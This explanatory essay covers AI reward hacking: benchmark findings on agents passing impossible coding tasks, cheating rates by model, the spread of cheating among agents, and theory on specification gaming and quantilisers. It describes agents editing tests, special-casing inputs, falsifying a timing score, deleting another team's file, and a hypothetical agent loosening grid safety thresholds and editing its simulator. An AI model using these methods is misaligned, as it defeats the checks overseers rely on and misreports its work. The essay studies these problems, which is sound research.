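The term "reward hacking" covers both loopholes and broken rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts behaviour as cheating only if a model leaves the stated scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows why the wording matters. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a strong chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final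 answer. But no rule prohibited the program, and OpenAI had trained the model to use tools. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five games. Five games are too few to rule out a usage rate as high as 45 per cent, but the change from 20 out of 20 is still large.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of this ambiguity. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told the agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking an instruction.

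OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of these impossible tasks when they came from real software projects with many files and one expected answer was wrong. On short, single-file problems it passed 2.9 per cent. The agents used four methods:

- editing the tests
- special-casing, in which the code recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer
- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything
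- counting how often the test has called the function, and changing the answer accordingly

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. A model that uses special-casing follows the instruction to leave the tests alone but violates the description.

These programs break a rule stated in the full instructions, although by the tests alone they are merely weak in a respect the specification does not cover. A bracket optimiser cannot break a stated rule if its program enforces the constraints. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

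### Clearer instructions and stricter tests

Small changes to the instructions made a large difference on short problems and a smaller difference on real projects. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help. The table shows cheating rates on tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

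| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | Real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | Real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

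The option to ask for help reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models. The larger reduction in the OpenAI models suggests that much of their cheating came from having no acceptable way to fail. Ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution, so the rates in this experiment probably overstate how often the same models cheated in everyday work.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it did not stop special-casing.

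*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used in scoring. It reports that simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, implying a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, without reducing success on the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

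An agent's behaviour also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. That wording comes close to permitting a loophole, so the figure does not measure open disobedience. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

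In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Of these results, this one most resembles abrupt failure, because one agent's cheating can lead many others to cheat, much as a buckled plate passes its load to the plates around it.

### What the differences between models show

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range.

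| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Like the bracket that meets its stress limit but bends too far, the agent met the literal request but damaged something that may not have been mentioned in it.

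All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so the loopholes alone cannot explain why one cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and another in 62.8 per cent. A conventional optimiser would take any gain its search found, but many of these agents usually did not, which is strong evidence that a capable model given an imperfect test will not inevitably cheat often. The rate also fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, so a developer's next model can cheat much less often. The tracker's results do not show which part of the training made the difference.

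More capable models do not necessarily cheat more. They generally did in *ImpossibleBench*, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In Gray Swan's tests, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least. The two sets of tasks are too different to show a trend over time.

The low rates are not zero, and they are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A model can also have a low average over 25 scenarios but cheat nearly every time in one of them, as GPT-6 Astra's use of the chess program suggests. If agents cheated on 0.8 per cent of tasks, a company that gave them a million similar tasks would have about 8,000 cases of cheating.

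Measured rates can also be too low because some cheating goes unnoticed. UK AISI describes its figures as lower bounds, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its transcript reviews may miss cases. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on *ImpossibleBench*'s short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on its real projects. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge detected clear cases well, while adding tests hidden from the agent helped only slightly.

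### AI systems that design parts

When an AI system designs a part, a simulation or a trained model usually replaces the test. The optimisers in ShapeBench, some of them based on language models, exploited such a model by producing cars with low predicted drag but visibly unrealistic shapes. Again, the specification did not cover the weakness. It did not require a realistic car, so the optimisers broke no rule.

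A language-model agent can also find improvements that also appear in another model. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the computer drawing. In its own simulation, it reduced the strain, or stretching of the metal, by a third, using $19 of language-model calls. This reduction was about ten times the variation from rebuilding the drawing.

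The researchers then tested a design from an earlier pilot session in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never seen, which included crimping the stent before insertion and damage to the metal. The design had 14 per cent less strain than the original stent, and its most damaged spot had 63 per cent less damage at full expansion. The agent had therefore not just exploited errors in its own simulation. The difference between a third and 14 per cent does not measure how much it exploited them, because the figures describe different designs. Both checks were calculations, so an error common to the two simulations could have gone unnoticed.

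For comparison, Tosca, an industrial shape optimisation program, reduced the original stent's strain by 10 per cent and then made no further improvement. Starting from one of the agent's redesigns, it reduced the strain to 20 per cent below the original stent's.

An agent that can write code can also change the program that measures its work. Zhong and colleagues cite a case in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 had altered a timing function to falsify its score. The car optimisers found real inputs for which the trained model's predictions were wrong, whereas o3 tampered with the measurement itself. An independent simulation that the agent cannot edit, like the one for the stent, can expose either kind of false improvement.

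## Whether the engineering lesson carries over to AI goals

Gray Swan found that some AI agents cheat often and others rarely, but this does not establish how a much more capable system would treat an imperfect goal. Several theorists argue that such a system would tend towards harmful extremes, and engineering offers a partial test of their argument.

### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an example to show how high-scoring solutions tend towards unintended extremes. A user tells an agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets of water in mind. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace.

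Suppose the user then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent moves less than that to build other agents, which flood the workplace instead. The user next sets the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water no longer raises the score, but the agent can still raise its chance of success. If building many helpers to keep refilling the cauldron would raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the agent builds them.

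The tie rod's designer stopped at a reliability index of 3.8 because more reliability would have required more metal. The cauldron agent's score includes no penalty for using helpers, so the agent has no reason to stop at 99.9 per cent. Adding that penalty would remove the plan to use helpers, but the score would still omit anything else the user forgot to penalize.

The failure of the 50-kilogram rule is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* defines this as a case where an agent prefers some plan X, its designer penalises X, and the agent switches to a very similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. Drela's optimiser did this when it replaced a thin spar box with a hollow in front of it.

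*Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the problem will recur only if the agent searches for plans by their results, the setting is too complicated for the designer to list all the similar plans, and the designer cannot define exactly what counts as a good result. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a designer who bans the centre can check every other square and be sure that none is equivalent. Chess is too complicated for that, but its rules define a win exactly. A bracket lies between chess and the cauldron, because its stress limit is exact but "suitable for production" is not.

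Yudkowsky assumes that human values are too complex to write down in full and a capable agent does not automatically adopt its designer's intentions. He claims that the problem is hard to fix with simple repairs, not that it is unsolvable.

### What happens to variables left out of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. This happens when changing an omitted variable frees something that can be used to improve the objective. A bracket's colour, for example, has no effect on its mass, so minimising mass does not favour an extreme colour.

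Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

If the AI's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled. The cantilever truss is a physical example. The shared resource was material, and the optimiser reduced an omitted attribute, stiffness against stray loads, almost to nothing.

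An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's utility below any chosen level:

- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. People value happiness x and beauty y equally, so their utility is x + y. Resources limit the two to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32.

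Suppose the world starts with x at 1 and y at 3, and an AI maximises x alone. If it uses spare resources first, it can raise x to 3.58 without touching y, and utility rises from 4 to 6.58. After that it can raise x only by taking from y. It ends with x at 4.25 and y at zero, and utility falls to 4.25.

This is still slightly better than the starting point, because y cannot go below zero. If y could fall to −10, the AI would lower it that far to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would fall to about −5.7. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) warns of this trade, in which a tiny gain on the stated measure causes an enormous loss elsewhere. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

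Neth objects that the theorem predicts harm only if the lower bounds are low. The theorem also excludes any utility function with a floor, although optimising a proxy can do harm in those cases too. Some incomplete objectives are harmless. If resources limit x + y to 5 and utility is x + 2y, an AI that maximises only y drives x to its minimum, which is also the best outcome for people.

Including every attribute in an AI's goals does not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent gives too much weight to the number of meals, its best plan may be to serve as many as possible without satisfying any customers.

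An objective can also be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. Its objective scores three of them correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, which causes a collision, so the AI chooses that one. Checkerboard patterns resulted from a similar error, since the structural model was accurate for most layouts but badly wrong for a few. The researchers prove that such objectives exist, even among those that pass strict checks, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce them.

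### Engineering as confirmation

Engineering optimisers behave much as the theory predicts, even though they have no desires and do not understand the people who use their designs. They removed braces that were unnecessary for the load case, and found new shapes when engineers forbade the old ones. More freedom to search sometimes made the results worse. For example, extra shape variables narrowed the useful range of Drela's airfoil. Yudkowsky expects the same of AI, because an agent that can find only ordinary plans may seem safe until it can find extraordinary ones.

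Fixing each fault as it appears may not be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so its code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

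Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe fixed objective must contain. They suggest the bound could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but that figure depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. Suppose perfect performance scores 1, acceptable performance scores 0.5, and optimising an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01. If a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome in one situation in a billion, their formula gives 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Language models learn from far more text than that, although most of it contains little information about what a particular designer wants. The formula also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes would not help much.

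The engineering record is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect the theory predicts than for its size. Most of GE's finalist brackets carried their pulling loads, and some airfoils tuned to a few speeds also improved between those speeds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where optimising a proxy drives the real goal to its minimum from cases where the real goal keeps improving. Engineering has examples of both improvement and near-total failure, and the theorems do not establish which is more likely for a given AI.

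### Engineering as evidence that the problem is manageable

People began to fly before anyone had a complete specification for an aircraft. Designers added margins, tested parts, and revised the rules when something went wrong. Adding margin sometimes required almost no trade-off, as in the trusses with a single load case. When carmakers strengthened only one side of their cars, IIHS began rating the other side too.

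The second half of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper supports this view. In their model, a person reviews the world at regular intervals and gives the AI a new objective each time, naming the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. If the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the reviews, utility rises at every step until those attributes are no more valuable than the next one. In the example with happiness and beauty, a person who stops the AI when beauty starts to fall gets 99 per cent of the best possible utility. An AI that had to leave omitted attributes unchanged would stop at that point without being told.

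The reviewer must therefore notice beauty falling, even though it isn't in the objective, and the AI must not obstruct the change of objective. The reviews must also come in time. After IIHS researchers described the small overlap problem, carmakers took 14 years to protect both sides of nearly all new cars. Society could tolerate that delay because each crash harmed a few people and cars were improving in other ways. Britain tightened its rules for box-girder bridges only after fatal collapses. Learning from failures this way does not work if the first serious failure is irreversible.

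### Where the analogy is weak

Engineers usually set margins on quantities they can measure. They know how much the strength of steel varies because they have pulled many samples to breaking point. Nobody has made similar measurements of how far a written goal departs from what its author wants. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. Engineers also rely on assumed distributions when they calculate the probability of structural failure, but they can compare those assumptions with data.

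Margin on a stated limit also does not protect against problems that the goal leaves out. Lowering the cauldron agent's limit from 50 to 40 kilograms would not stop it from building helpers. Engineers have had the same difficulty with buffet and vibration, but they could use physics to look for what might be missing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes contracts as a closer comparison. A contract cannot cover every circumstance, and people fill the gaps with shared ideas of what is wrong. The paper concludes that an AI needs a similar ability to take into account what a community considers wrong.

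The largest difference is that a structure is passive. Unlike the grid agent, a truss does not look for a way around a lower stress limit or edit the program that checks it. Engineers can also load a spare truss until it collapses, but nobody can safely test a powerful agent by letting it cause a catastrophe.

Crash tests and fuel tests are better comparisons than trusses here, because carmakers respond to limits. Stricter crash tests still improved cars, but carmakers could not alter the barrier in IIHS's laboratory. When Volkswagen found a way to defeat an emissions test, the remedy came from outside investigators and the law. An agent that can change its own tests weakens the part of the system that revision depends on.

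Some differences make AI easier to manage. Unlike a truss program, a language model can ask whether the engineer has forgotten a load. GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible programming tasks when it had the option to ask for help.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any result that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The bracket contest would have worked this way if GE had accepted any part below 500 grams. Entrants would then have had less reason to design right up to the stress limit. However, satisficing does not require any margin, and a 499-gram bracket could still fail abruptly or vibrate badly.

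Yudkowsky considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also passes that threshold. If some part of the agent's program chooses among acceptable plans by another standard, such as which takes the least disk space to store, the agent may flood the room. It could also meet its threshold by building a second agent that maximises. Satisficing therefore gives little protection against weaknesses that the specification does not cover. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an attempt to go further and design agents with no utility function.

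### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser as a more exact form of satisficing. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

Suppose that human assistants asked to fill the cauldron behave as follows.

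| What the assistant does | Share of cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up early | 60% | 2 |
| Half fills the cauldron | 30% | 5 |
| Fills it | 9.9% | 9 |
| Leaves a hose running and floods the room | 0.1% | 10 |

The score does not count flood damage, which is worth 100 points. The next table compares a maximiser, three quantilisers and imitation of the assistants.

| Method | Average score | Chance of a flood | Average score minus damage |
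|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the assistants | 3.6 | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| Choose from the best half | 5.2 | 0.2% | 5.0 |
| Choose from the best tenth | 9.0 | 1% | 8.0 |
| Choose from the best hundredth | 9.1 | 10% | −0.9 |
| Maximise | 10 | 100% | −90 |

Choosing from the best tenth gives up a tenth of the maximum score and makes a flood 100 times less likely than maximising does. Narrowing the choice to the best hundredth adds only 0.1 points to the score and makes a flood ten times more likely. As with a safety factor, the right fraction depends on how bad the failure would be.

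A quantiliser that chooses from the best fraction q of actions never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) therefore concludes that choosing from the best tenth causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. This limit applies to any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of. If no assistant would ever build an army of helpers, the quantiliser won't either.

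Quantilisation mainly addresses weaknesses that the specification does not cover, and it helps less with stated limits. If ordinary actions break a limit 2 per cent of the time, a quantiliser that chooses from the best tenth of those actions may break it 20 per cent of the time. Quantilisation also makes the worst actions rarer, but their consequences are just as abrupt.

MIRI warns that a quantiliser's safety depends entirely on which actions are chosen as ordinary, and that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Over 100 independent tasks, the best-tenth quantiliser in the example has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one flood, compared with 10 per cent for the assistants. The bound on harm also weakens when a plan has several steps. If the agent chooses each of ten steps separately from the best tenth, a harmful sequence could in principle be ten billion times as likely as in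 ordinary behaviour.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three games with misleading scores. One rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilisers trained on human play beat the optimisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better in the hopping game and somewhat worse in the other two. In theory, the quantiliser's guarantee holds only if the score cannot understate true performance by more than a fixed amount.

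Developers already use a related method called best-of-N, which samples N actions and takes the one with the highest score. It makes no action more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so best-of-ten and a best-tenth quantiliser can each make an action at most ten times as likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-N to AI models that control robots. As N grew, the method increasingly picked actions whose predicted scores were too high.

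The researchers then fixed N at 75 and tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions. The better settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from the unassisted model's 43.8 per cent. Spreading the choice very widely lost most of that gain.

Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result in general terms. Under mild conditions, an agent with even a very crude objective can leave people better off than they were without it if it optimises weakly enough. The proof does not show developers how to find the right strength of optimisation.

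### Worst-case objectives

A worst-case objective is the closest counterpart to robust design. The designer lists several goals that people might have, and the AI chooses the plan whose lowest score across those goals is highest. In Neth's example, a designer unsure whether people value happiness or beauty could tell the AI to maximise whichever of the two is lower. The AI would then choose 3.32 of each, which is the best state.

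This works because beauty is on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the designer allows for every possible harm to omitted attributes, the only plan with an acceptable worst case is to switch the AI off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of something else for a tiny gain on its objective. An uncertainty set that is too large causes a similar but less extreme problem for a truss.

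An AI might become cautious without being told to. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's argument because an agent is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. Trusses partly support this objection, since the optimiser restored the missing braces when loads were uncertain. But it did so because a swinging joint would have raised compliance, the quantity it minimised. Uncertainty about loads would not have made it account for vibration.

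Worst-case objectives therefore protect stated limits only against the kinds of error the designer listed, which may not include abrupt failures or omitted requirements. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reduces the need for a list by lowering the estimated score of a language model's answer when it differs from those the model usually gives. For example, with a penalty of half a point per unit of unfamiliarity, an answer with a score of 10 and an unfamiliarity of 6 ends up with 7, and loses to an answer with a score of 9 and an unfamiliarity of 1, which ends up with 8.5. The penalty would also lower the score of an unusual answer that really was better.
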